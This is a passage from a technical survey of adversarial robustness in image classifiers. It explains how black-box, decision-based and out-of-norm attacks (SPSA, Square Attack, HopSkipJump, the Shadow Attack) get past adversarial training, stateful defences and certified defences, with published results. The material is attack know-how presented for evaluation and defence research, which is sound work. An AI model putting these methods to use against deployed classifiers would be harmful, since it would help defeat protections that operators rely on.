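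For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, measuring each slope separately would take 301,056 evaluations for a single gradient. SPSA changes all the values at once, each randomly up or down by δ. If v is the list of random signs, +1 or −1, the estimate is

g = v · (f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)) / (2δ)

In the earlier three-pixel example, the margin's slopes were −12, 6 and 4. With three pixels there are four different sign patterns, apart from reversals:

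| Signs | Slope along v | Estimated slopes |
|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | −2 | −2, −2, −2 |
| +, +, − | −10 | −10, −10, 10 |
| +, −, + | −14 | −14, 14, −14 |
| +, −, − | −22 | −22, 22, 22 |
| Average | | −12, 6, 4 |

Each estimate mixes the effects of all three pixels, and three of the four get at least one sign wrong. Their average is exactly right because the interference between pixels cancels. With thousands of pixels the attacker can't try every pattern, so he averages the estimates from a large random sample of patterns, then takes a step and projects the result back into the perturbation set, as in PGD.

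SPSA reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network below 5% with 2,048 evaluations. It needed more for ImageNet pictures, which are larger. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA and two other gradient-free methods, at ε = 2/255, to attack an undefended ImageNet network whose accuracy was 75%. Natural evolution strategies (NES) samples random directions, as SPSA does, while zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) works on individual pixel values. The table gives the remaining accuracy after at most 300 steps.

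| Estimates averaged at each step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The network had no defence, yet an evaluator who ran only the least computationally demanding version of ZOO would have measured an accuracy of 72%. A failed black-box attack can therefore mislead as badly as a failed gradient attack. For their main experiments, Uesato and colleagues averaged 8,192 estimates at each of up to 100 steps. One picture could therefore require more than 800,000 evaluations, though many attacks finished within ten steps.

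Square Attack, the method that Grabinski's group used under the name Squares, doesn't estimate a slope. It repeats a simple trial:

1. The attacker picks a random square within the picture.
2. He shifts the colour values in it to the edge of the permitted range, ε above or below the original.
3. He submits the picture and keeps the change if the margin has fallen. Otherwise he undoes it.

The squares shrink as the search goes on. The changes are as large as the limit allows, so small irregularities in the loss surface have little effect on them. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) allowed the attack 1,000 queries per image. They note that in its original ImageNet tests, it needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier methods.

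Score-based attacks can also fail. On the network whose logits were multiplied by 100, the probabilities round to exactly 1 and 0 for most pictures. An attacker who sees only those probabilities learns nothing from small changes to those pictures, just like an attacker who follows the gradient of cross-entropy.

### Searching with labels alone

A decision-based attacker needs only the model's predicted label, so flat scores can't stop the attack. The Boundary Attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018) starts with a picture that the model labels differently from the original, such as random noise or a photograph of something else. The attacker makes a small random change that keeps the picture about as far from the original, then a small move towards the original, and keeps the result if the label still differs from the original's. Over many repetitions, the picture comes to resemble the original.

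HopSkipJump, published by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright in 2020, makes better use of the answers. Each round has three steps:

1. The attacker runs a binary search along the line between the mislabelled picture and the original, to find a point very close to the boundary between right and wrong labels.
2. He submits many slightly altered versions of that point and averages the alterations, with a plus sign for those that gave a wrong label and a minus sign for those that gave the right one. The average points away from the region where the model is right.
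3. He moves the picture in that direction and starts the next round.

A flat gradient doesn't affect a decision-based search. In the one-input model from the section on exact search, the margin is flat around the original input, but the attacker can start from x = 1, where the model is wrong, and find the boundary at 0.9. The attacker uses the same binary search as the exact solver, with one query per step. However, the solver's answer at 0.5 covered every input within that distance of the original, while the attacker's query at 0.5 tests only that input. The attacker can therefore find an adversarial example but can't prove that none is closer.

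Decision-based attacks use only the model's labels, which carry little information, so they usually need the most queries. SignFlip, a newer attack for L-infinity limits, is meant to need fewer. The attacker repeatedly shrinks the perturbation and reverses the direction of change for a few randomly chosen pixels, keeping each step only if the label stays wrong.

| Attack | What the attacker must observe | Typical queries |
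|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a ready-made substitute | Nothing | None before the attack |
| Transfer from a substitute trained on the target's answers | Labels | Often thousands, but only once |
| Square Attack | Scores | Up to 1,000 per picture in *RobustBlack* |
| SPSA | Scores | About 2,000 per picture on CIFAR-10, up to hundreds of thousands on ImageNet |
| SignFlip | Labels | Up to 1,000 per picture in *RobustBlack* |
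| Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump | Labels | Thousands or more per picture |

### Networks that spoil the attack they train on

Before PGD became the usual choice, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained a large ImageNet network, Inception v3, on single-step attacks. They used a targeted version of FGSM that aims for the label with the lowest predicted probability. The network resisted single-step attacks but not multi-step attacks, which seldom transferred from one network to another. The researchers therefore concluded that the network should also be safe from black-box attackers.

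Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that this conclusion was wrong. They computed single-step attacks on other networks and tested the trained network on the resulting images. The table gives error rates at ε = 16/256. In the last column, the attacker randomly perturbs the image by half the limit before computing a single gradient.

| Network | No attack | White-box, one step | One step, transferred from Inception v4 | White-box, random move and one step |
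|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% |
| Inception v3, adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% |

The white-box attack did much more damage to the ordinary networks than the transferred one. The two adversarially trained networks instead made about ten percentage points more errors under the transferred attack. The effect was larger on one MNIST network, which misclassified 3.7% of white-box FGSM images and 29.3% of transferred ones.

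Tramèr and colleagues explain this by noting that single-step training can reach a low loss in two very different ways. The network can become robust, so that no permitted change raises the loss much, or its loss surface can bend so sharply near each training picture that one gradient gives a poor direction. On the ordinary Inception v3, the single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The gradient was larger on average in the adversarially trained network, so the attack was weaker because the gradient pointed in a poor direction, not because it had vanished.

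Mądry and colleagues had attributed a similar reversal to overfitting to FGSM pictures. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 were also weaker against undefended networks. These attacks raised the error rate of Inception v4 to 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for attacks computed on the ordinary Inception v3. So besides learning to recognise the pictures used in its training, the network had made the attack produce weaker pictures.

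When a random move preceded the single white-box step, the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 rose to 64.8% (last column of the table), well above the 36.3% from the transferred attack. The model had therefore seemed robust partly because the earlier white-box attack was weak. With the better attack, white-box error was higher than transferred error, as is usual.

Tramèr and colleagues took some of their training attacks from other, fixed networks, so the network in training couldn't weaken those attacks by making its own gradient less useful. This method, ensemble adversarial training, reduced the worst error rate of Inception ResNet v2 across 20 combinations of attack and substitute network from 34.5% to 27.0%. But an attacker with the weights could still do about as much damage as before by taking several gradient steps or making a random move first.

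The same Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 defence competition, which scored each entry by its average accuracy under other entrants' black-box attacks. The eventual winner was the guided denoiser, a neural network that cleans each picture before classification. Its accuracy averaged 95.3% but was as low as 11.8% on some attacks. The accuracy of another entry, which added random changes to Tramèr's published network, never fell below 53.6%. A defence can raise its average by withstanding weak attacks, but a real attacker would choose the strongest.

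### Gradient-free search against four kinds of defence

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to test whether defences were robust or merely made adversarial examples hard for gradient and transfer attacks to find. For comparison, they ran white-box attacks where these were easier. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and on ImageNet at ε = 2/255.

| Defence | Earlier kind of test | Accuracy in that test | Stronger test | Accuracy left |
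|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Transferred FGSM | 75% | SPSA | About 10% |
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | Transferred PGD | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| Guided denoiser, ImageNet | Transfer from the undefended classifier | 75% | White-box PGD on the whole system | 0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD, CIFAR-10 | White-box PGD | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

PixelDefend cleans a picture by moving it towards pictures that a generative network considers likely. Backpropagation through this long procedure is impractical without a workaround such as BPDA, but SPSA needs only the final scores. Because each query runs the full cleaning procedure, the attack needed so much computation that Uesato and colleagues tested only 100 pictures. With that sample size, the true accuracy could reasonably lie between about 5% and 18%. They also point out that the heavy computation hides adversarial examples, since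 a longer search might have found more.

JPEG compression rounds the numbers that describe an image, so it has no useful gradient. Adversarial images computed on the undefended classifier lost some of their effect when compressed, but an SPSA attack on the compressor and classifier together reduced accuracy to zero.

The guided denoiser, the differentiable cleaning network from the section on gradient masking, fell to 0% accuracy under ordinary PGD. This result shows that the earlier transfer attack was weak, not that black-box attacks are powerful. Even when a substitute model shares the target's weights, attacks built on it can transfer poorly if another component of the target alters the image first.

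SPSA did worse than PGD on the network trained with PGD. Uesato and colleagues had not expected this network's gradients to be masked, but ran SPSA in case training had subtly masked them. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of pictures, and counting those as broken would lower the measured robust accuracy from 47% to about 46.8%. If the network's apparent robustness came from misleading gradients, a search that used hundreds of thousands of evaluations and no gradients should have broken many more pictures. But SPSA, like PGD, changes the whole picture by small amounts, so it could miss the same isolated peaks. Uesato and colleagues call the result "far from conclusive".

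### Black-box attacks on stronger ImageNet defences

*RobustBlack* provides the most extensive evidence that adversarial training also protects against black-box attacks. Djilani and colleagues observed that researchers had mostly developed these attacks against undefended networks, often with large perturbation limits. They ran 13 of the attacks on ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, with and without PGD adversarial training, using 5,000 images and ε = 4/255. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the network's prediction.

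| Attack | Family | Success, ordinary ResNet-50 | Success, adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | Transfer with queries | 81.08% | 2.83% |
| TREMBA | Transfer with queries | 89.56% | 3.56% |
| Square Attack | Score-based | 79.04% | 16.06% |

TREMBA trains a generator of perturbations on substitute networks, then queries the target to search among the generator's outputs. Four times as much computation made little difference to BASES and TREMBA, which then succeeded 2.56% and 5.24% of the time against the adversarially trained network. Square Attack, which uses neither a gradient nor a substitute network, was the most successful black-box attack but still failed on about five images in six.

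Djilani and colleagues then attacked nine robust networks from RobustBench, the public ranking based on AutoAttack. Networks that did better against AutoAttack generally did better against black-box attacks too. The next table shows this trend and its limits in five of the networks.

| Network and defence | AutoAttack | Square Attack | TREMBA | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
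| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 43.8% | 16.1% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Swin-B, adversarial training with much more varied data | 27.1% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Swin-L, the same with a larger network | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Robust and ordinary network combined | 25.5% | Not reported | 2.9% | 4.8% |

AutoAttack's success rate roughly halved from ResNet-18 to Swin-B, and Square Attack's fell by more than half. The black-box attacks' success rates barely changed with the larger Swin-L. The combined network resisted AutoAttack best but was the most vulnerable of the five to BASES. Djilani and colleagues suspect that its ordinary half made it vulnerable, because most transfer attacks use ordinary networks as substitutes. A defence can therefore rise in a white-box ranking while becoming easier to attack by transfer.

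Some of the low success rates also reflect a poor choice of substitute. When Djilani and colleagues replaced or supplemented ordinary substitutes with robust ones, the success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55% for BASES and from 0.53% to 8.16% for GHOST, another transfer attack. Across the robust targets, robust substitutes raised the success rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Against an undefended network, they did worse than ordinary substitutes by an average of 35.2 points. The input gradients of robust networks align more closely with each other than with those of ordinary networks, even when the designs differ. Published defences therefore give attackers better substitutes for attacking robust targets, though even the best of these attacks succeeded less than half as often as AutoAttack.

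Two other benchmarks support parts of this account. According to Djilani and colleagues, BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues' earlier comparison of 59 black-box attacks, also found that attacks transfer better when the substitute and the target have had similar training. *TransferBench*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, argues that earlier tests of transfer attacks using several substitutes were systematically biased because they overlooked robust targets and the choice of substitutes, and did not check whether the queries were necessary. This supports *RobustBlack*'s criticism of weak targets but isn't an independent measurement of Square Attack.

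The earlier Square Attack results from Grabinski's group agree with *RobustBlack* on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The evidence that adversarial training helps against black-box attacks is therefore strongest for ImageNet and for small ε.

### How both findings can be true

Tramèr's networks and PixelDefend looked robust because their tests were weak. The networks were tested against a single gradient step near the original picture, where their loss surface was misleading, and PixelDefend was tested against attacks that couldn't get through its cleaning procedure. These tests missed many adversarial examples that another kind of attack could find.

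The networks in *RobustBlack* had already been tested against AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks, including Square Attack, so a black-box attack could reveal little more. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8% of pictures and Square Attack, with 1,000 queries, on 16.1%. AutoAttack therefore succeeded where Square Attack failed on at least 27.7% of all pictures.

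In every study, when the white-box attack was strong, it did more damage than the black-box attacks, as expected. The randomised single-step attack did more damage to Tramèr's networks than the transferred attack, PGD beat SPSA on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and AutoAttack beat all the black-box attacks on ImageNet.

Djilani and colleagues took their defended networks from a ranking that tends to expose defences with badly masked gradients. They left for future work defences based on randomness or obfuscation, the kinds that Uesato and colleagues broke most easily. *RobustBlack* therefore provides good evidence about defences that have survived strong white-box tests, but little about a new defence whose designers have tried only one gradient attack.

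Its low success rates also don't measure robust accuracy, because they describe attackers with particular substitute models and limited queries. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where SPSA could use hundreds of thousands of evaluations per image, the black-box result differed from PGD's by only four percentage points. With 1,000 queries on ImageNet, Square Attack succeeded about a third as often as AutoAttack. The datasets and attacks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an attacker with more queries would do better than 16%. Djilani and colleagues also report that Square Attack reached 79% when they raised ε to 16/255 and doubled the number of queries. Because they changed both at once, this result doesn't show what extra queries alone would achieve.

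### Query limits and detection

When a company offers a classifier over the internet, the number of queries an attack needs can determine whether it is practical. If the company allows each account 100 pictures a day, an attack that takes 1,000 queries needs ten days, and one that takes 800,000 needs about 22 years. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could finish the longer attack in eight days, so a limit per account works only if accounts are hard to obtain. In other cases an attacker may be unable to query the model directly, as in Tramèr and colleagues' example of a classifier inside a larger system, such as a self-driving car. An attacker who can buy the product may still be able to test it as often as he likes.

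Another defence is to detect the pattern of an attack. A stateful defence records recent queries and raises an alarm when many of them are nearly the same. Successive pictures in Square Attack differ only within one square, which makes them easy to match. Attackers can respond by spreading queries over several accounts or making them less alike, as Hong's group did with random noise. Several stateful defences have recently been claimed to be 100% robust to query-based attacks. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2026) disputes those claims and reports weaknesses, some of them shared between defences. It also notes that stateful defences are not meant to stop attacks that need no queries. A transferred picture, for example, arrives only once, so there are no similar queries to match it with.

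Other defences, like the noisy ones that Hong's group broke, alter the model's answers instead of recording queries. One changes the scores to lead a score-based attacker in the wrong direction, without reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures. This can't mislead a decision-based attacker, who ignores the scores. *Counter-Samples* proposes a defence that keeps no record of past queries. It alters each picture it receives to work against the attacker's goal, then evaluates the altered version instead. The paper reports better results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than earlier defences against black-box attacks.

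Processing that was not meant as a defense can still make a black-box attack look weaker than it is. Most systems resize or otherwise process a picture before classifying it. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) found that this made decision-based attacks up to seven times less effective when the attacker did not account for it, but that attacks adapted to the processing easily overcame this loss.

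All these barriers make adversarial examples harder to find, but they are not evidence that fewer exist. A company can reasonably count them as protection for its service, but an evaluator measuring the model's own robustness should switch them off and run the attack without a query limit.

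## Perturbations outside the set used in training

Exact search and black-box attacks can find adversarial examples that PGD missed within the perturbation set used in training. An attacker who can change the picture in ways outside that set may succeed even if PGD missed nothing within it.

### How norm limits overlap

An MNIST picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.3, an attacker can move every pixel by 0.3 at once. The L2 length of that change is

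√(784 × 0.3²) = 28 × 0.3 = 8.4

An attacker with an L2 limit of 1 is restricted to a much smaller total change than the L-infinity limit allows, but can concentrate all of it on one pixel and turn that pixel from black to white. The L-infinity limit doesn't allow this, so neither set of perturbations contains the other.

| Limit | Largest change to one pixel | Largest L2 length | Pixels that can go from black to white |
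|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 0 |
| L2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2, 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| L1, 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| L0, 12 pixels | 1 | 3.5 | 12 |

Robustness to one set of perturbations guarantees robustness to another only when the first set contains the second. Any perturbation with an L2 length of at most 0.3 also satisfies the L-infinity limit of 0.3, because no single pixel can change by more than the L2 length of the whole perturbation. For L2 limits between 0.3 and 8.4, neither set contains the other.

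Random testing would not reveal the difference. In a random change of L2 length 1, a typical pixel moves by about 1/28, or 0.036, and the chance that any pixel moves by more than 0.3 is below one in a trillion. L-infinity training therefore covers almost every change within the L2 limit. An attacker can deliberately choose the exceptions, which concentrate the change on a few pixels.

### Mądry's MNIST network under other norms

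When Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack their MNIST network, they limited the change to each pixel to 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, removed this limit. They used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which looks for a change δ that minimises

c · f(x + δ) + β · ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

Here f falls as the wrong label's score rises relative to the right label's, and c and β are weights. A larger β gives the L1 term more weight, which favours large changes to a few pixels. Sharma and Chen computed the attack on three undefended networks and submitted 1,000 altered test images to the defended one.

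At one setting, 94.5% of the EAD pictures fooled the network. The successful changes had an average L1 size of 34.3, the same total as turning about 34 pixels from black to white. PGD needed ε = 0.8 to reach 99.9%, with an average L1 size of 270.5. Sharma and Chen argue from side-by-side examples that the EAD pictures look much less distorted. They report success rates with average sizes, which don't give the network's accuracy at any fixed limit.

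They also trained the network with a larger L-infinity limit of ε = 0.4, but its accuracy fell to 11.35% even on unaltered pictures, little better than guessing among ten digits. A network can still be robust at this limit. One that Tjeng's group checked exactly had a robust accuracy of 51% at ε = 0.4, but PGD training had failed to find such a network.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) measured accuracy at fixed limits on perturbation size in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. They ran many attacks and kept the most successful one for each picture.

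| Limit | Ordinary network | Mądry's network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 0% | 88% |
| L2, 1.5 | 8% | 35% |
| L0, 12 pixels | 19% | 0% |

Adversarial training helped somewhat under the L2 limit but made the network easier to fool when the attacker could change a few pixels freely. Changing four pixels fooled Mądry's adversarially trained network on half the pictures, while the ordinary network required nine. Even under the L-infinity norm, accuracy fell from 88% at the training limit of 0.3 to about 50% at 0.34.

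The L2 result also corrects an earlier one from Mądry's group, whose PGD tests implied that the typical image needed an L2 change of more than 5 to be misclassified. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels, found adversarial examples at a median distance of 1.4. At a limit of 1.5, it reduced accuracy to 37%, while an iterative gradient attack left accuracy at 88%.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explain this by the threshold filters that Mądry's group had found in the network's first layer. Some of these compute

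max(0, α · (x − 0.3))

for a pixel value x and a positive constant α. Most MNIST pixels are black. An L2 attacker can push a few of them past 0.3, but the filter's slope is zero until they get there, so the gradient doesn't show him which pixels to choose. The one-input model in the section on exact search fails in the same way. Athalye's group found no gradient masking in PGD training under the L-infinity limit, but the same kind of training can mask gradients for attacks under other norms.

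Schott and colleagues describe the network as overfitted to the L-infinity norm. Tramèr and Boneh consider similar criticism somewhat unfair, because the network does what its designers trained it to do. The failure still matters to users, as it does with any attack beyond a defence's stated limits.

### Rotations and shifts

Small rotations and shifts can also take a picture far outside the norm limits. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They searched using 200 steps along the gradient, the worst of ten random choices, and a grid of 775 combinations of angle and shift. The table gives the remaining accuracy.

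| Network | No change | Gradient | Worst of ten | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity training | 98.7% | 81.2% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity training | 80.2% | 33.2% | 19.4% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, the adversarially trained network did far worse than the ordinary one under the grid search. Shifts caused most of this difference. With shifts alone, accuracy was 89.8% for the ordinary network and 34.1% for the adversarially trained one, whereas with rotations alone both stayed near 71%. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved accuracy by about three percentage points.

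An evaluator who relied on the gradient would have reported 81.2% accuracy under attack for a network whose actual figure was at most 1.2%. The attacker adjusts only three numbers (an angle and two shifts). Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss over these numbers has many low peaks and, on MNIST, large flat regions. A gradient search easily gets stuck in both. Ten random guesses did better and need no access to the weights.

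Training on these changes can make a network much more robust to them. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each picture. Under the grid search, accuracy rose to 97.3% on MNIST and 69.2% on CIFAR-10. But they also found that an attacker can combine spatial changes with pixel noise, and that the damage from the two roughly adds up.

### Attacks the designers did not foresee

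No designer can train against every possible change. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested what training against familiar attacks does for unfamiliar ones. Grabinski's group had tried an unseen search method within the usual limits, whereas this study used different kinds of change. It held back six attacks:

- L1 changes to the pixels.
- Elastic, which warps the picture smoothly.
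- JPEG, which alters the numbers that the compressed file stores.
- Fog and Snow, which simulate weather and adjust it to mislead the network.
- Gabor, which covers the picture with patterned noise.

The networks classified photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. For each attack A, Kang and colleagues measured a network's accuracy at six strengths and compared it with ATA, the best accuracy they had achieved by training against that same attack:

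score(A) = 100 × (sum of the network's six accuracies) / (sum of the six ATA values)

For example, a network scores 50 if its accuracy averages 30% where ATA averages 60%. In the table, ε is on the 0-to-255 scale, and the last column is the average score on the six held-back attacks.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | L-infinity score | Held-back attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
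| L-infinity, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity, ε = 16, and L2, ε = 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Between ε = 4 and ε = 16, the L-infinity score rose by 17 points while the score on held-back attacks fell by almost 5. A designer who tested only under the L-infinity norm would have picked the network that did worse on the held-back attacks. Training against L-infinity and L2 attacks together took twice the computation of L2 training alone and improved on L2 training's best score by only 0.2 points.

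Kang and colleagues found that moderate L-infinity training tripled the score on attacks not used in training. L2 training did better still, improving the score substantially on every such attack except Fog. These results are more favourable than their conclusion that current defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks, but a large gap remains, since networks trained against a particular attack can score above 80 on it.

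The strength of an unfamiliar attack also matters. One L2-trained network seemed to resist the Elastic attack when the warping was slight, but its accuracy collapsed under stronger warping. Testing only at low strength would have suggested that L2 robustness carries over to warping.

AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each training picture and uses no adversarial examples, raised the held-back score of an ordinary network from 13.2 to 23.2. This gain is smaller than that from adversarial training, but AugMix also slightly raised accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 94.2% to 95.1%.

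### Why one kind of robustness can exclude another

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data, training a model against more kinds of perturbation can't make it robust to all of them, however good the training.

They consider a simple artificial task with two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1. Here η = α/√d for a constant α, so when d is large, one weak feature barely helps predict the label, but all d together can predict it well.

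An L-infinity attacker with a limit of 2η can shift every weak feature by −2yη, so that they all point to the wrong label. If 2η is small, this attacker can barely change the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can reverse the strong feature but can hardly affect the sum of the weak ones.

When the L-infinity attacker shifts the weak features of an input labelled +1, the strong feature still points to +1 but the weak features point to −1. When the L1 attacker reverses the strong feature of an input labelled −1, that input also has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. The two attacked inputs follow exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, and their average is 50%, no better than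 always giving the same label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, α is 3 and p₀ is 0.95. Then η is 0.03 and the L-infinity limit is 0.06.

| Classifier | No attack | Weak features shifted by 0.06 | Strong feature reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Adds up the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A classifier could mix the two kinds of feature, but it would only divide the same 100% differently.

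Tramèr and Boneh also prove a similar result for L-infinity noise and small rotations or shifts. They arrange the features in a grid, so that a shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. If the strong feature can end up in N positions, the average error is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N. A shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction gives N = 49.

The theorems hold for every classifier, including one with unlimited training data, but they depend on the artificial task and on the chosen limits. The argument fails if the limits are too small for the L-infinity attacker to reverse all the weak features or for the L1 attacker to reverse the strong one. Real pictures contain features of many strengths that depend on one another, and Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler. They suggest only that networks may rely on superficial patterns with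 similar properties. The proof therefore shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but measuring its size for photographs requires experiments.

### Training against several kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh attacked each training image in several ways. The "max" strategy trains on the altered version with the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. On CIFAR-10 they used an L-infinity limit of 4/255 and an L1 limit of 2,000/255, or about 7.8. In the last column, an image counts as safe only if both kinds of attack fail on it.

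| Trained against | L-infinity | L1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, with the "max" strategy | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

L1 training gave considerable protection against L-infinity attacks, but not the reverse. Training one network on both kinds of attack brought accuracy to 61.1%. Without a trade-off, that network could in principle have matched the separately trained networks and reached 66.2%, about five percentage points higher.

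On MNIST, accuracy under attack fell much further. Separate networks reached 91.1% under an L-infinity limit of 0.3, 78.5% under an L1 limit of 10 and 71.8% under an L2 limit of 2. The best single network trained on all three withstood every attack on only 52.4% of images. It had again learned threshold filters, which resist L-infinity attacks but mask the gradient for the other two, so the gradient attacks used in training missed many of the L1 and L2 adversarial examples that the network needed to learn from. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training with gradient-free attacks or certified methods, but gradient-free attacks need far more computation, and certified methods guarantee much less robustness than adversarial training appears to achieve.

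An attacker can also combine different kinds of change in one picture, for example half the permitted rotation and shift with half the permitted noise. Tramèr and Boneh tried such mixtures on networks trained with the "max" strategy.

| Dataset and kinds of change | One kind per picture | Mixtures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity and spatial | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and spatial | 65.7% | 56.0% |
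| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Combining two kinds of pixel noise did little extra damage. Tramèr and Boneh prove that it does none to a linear classifier, and networks are often nearly linear near a given image. Combining noise with rotations and shifts did much more damage, so even a network trained on each kind separately can be weak against the combination.

The computation for these strategies grows in proportion to the number of attacks. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposes stochastic adversarial training, which covers the different kinds of perturbation over the course of training instead of using them all at once. Better training may narrow the gaps that Tramèr and Boneh measured in 2019, but it can't remove the trade-off on data that meets the assumptions of their theorems.

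### Certificates for the wrong label

Certificates don't cover changes outside their perturbation set either. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) used such changes to make certified classifiers give a wrong label with a certificate.

One of their targets was randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The more the copies agree, the larger the L2 distance within which the defence can guarantee that its label won't change. In a common form of the guarantee, this distance, called the certified radius, is

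R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. Φ⁻¹ turns that share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5 and p is 90%, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The Shadow Attack drops the norm limit and instead penalises changes that would look unnatural:

maximise L(θ, x + δ) − λ_c · C(δ) − λ_tv · TV(δ) − λ_s · Dissim(δ)

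C grows with the average change to each colour, TV grows when neighbouring pixels change by different amounts, and Dissim grows when red, green and blue change differently. The λs are weights. The resulting perturbation is a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas. It can be very large under any norm without being obvious to a viewer. To obtain a certificate as well, the attacker raises the probability of one wrong label across 400 noisy copies of the image at once. In one example, the defence labelled a black swan as a hook and gave that label a large certified radius.

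The most flexible version of the attack found an adversarial example whenever the smoothed classifier did not abstain. The table compares the average certified radii.

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
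| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers had stronger certificates than answers on ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, this was true only at the lowest noise level, and the difference was slight. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target labels per ImageNet picture to save computation, so trying more might have produced stronger certificates.

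They also attacked CROWN-IBP, which trains networks to be certifiable under an L-infinity limit. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, eight larger networks gave a correct label with a certificate to an average of 28.8% of unaltered images, and a wrong label with a certificate to 32.7% of the attacked versions.

None of these certificates was false, as Ghiasi and colleagues say. A certificate guarantees only that pictures within ε of the submitted one get the same label, not that the label is right. Suppose pictures lie along a line with the original at 0, and the model gives the right label below 2 and the wrong one above it. If ε is 0.5, an attacker who stops at 2.1 gets no certificate, because the label changes within 0.5 of his picture. If he goes on to 3, he gets a valid certificate, because every picture from 2.5 to 3.5 has the same wrong label. A larger change therefore helps the attacker, provided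 that people still recognise the object.

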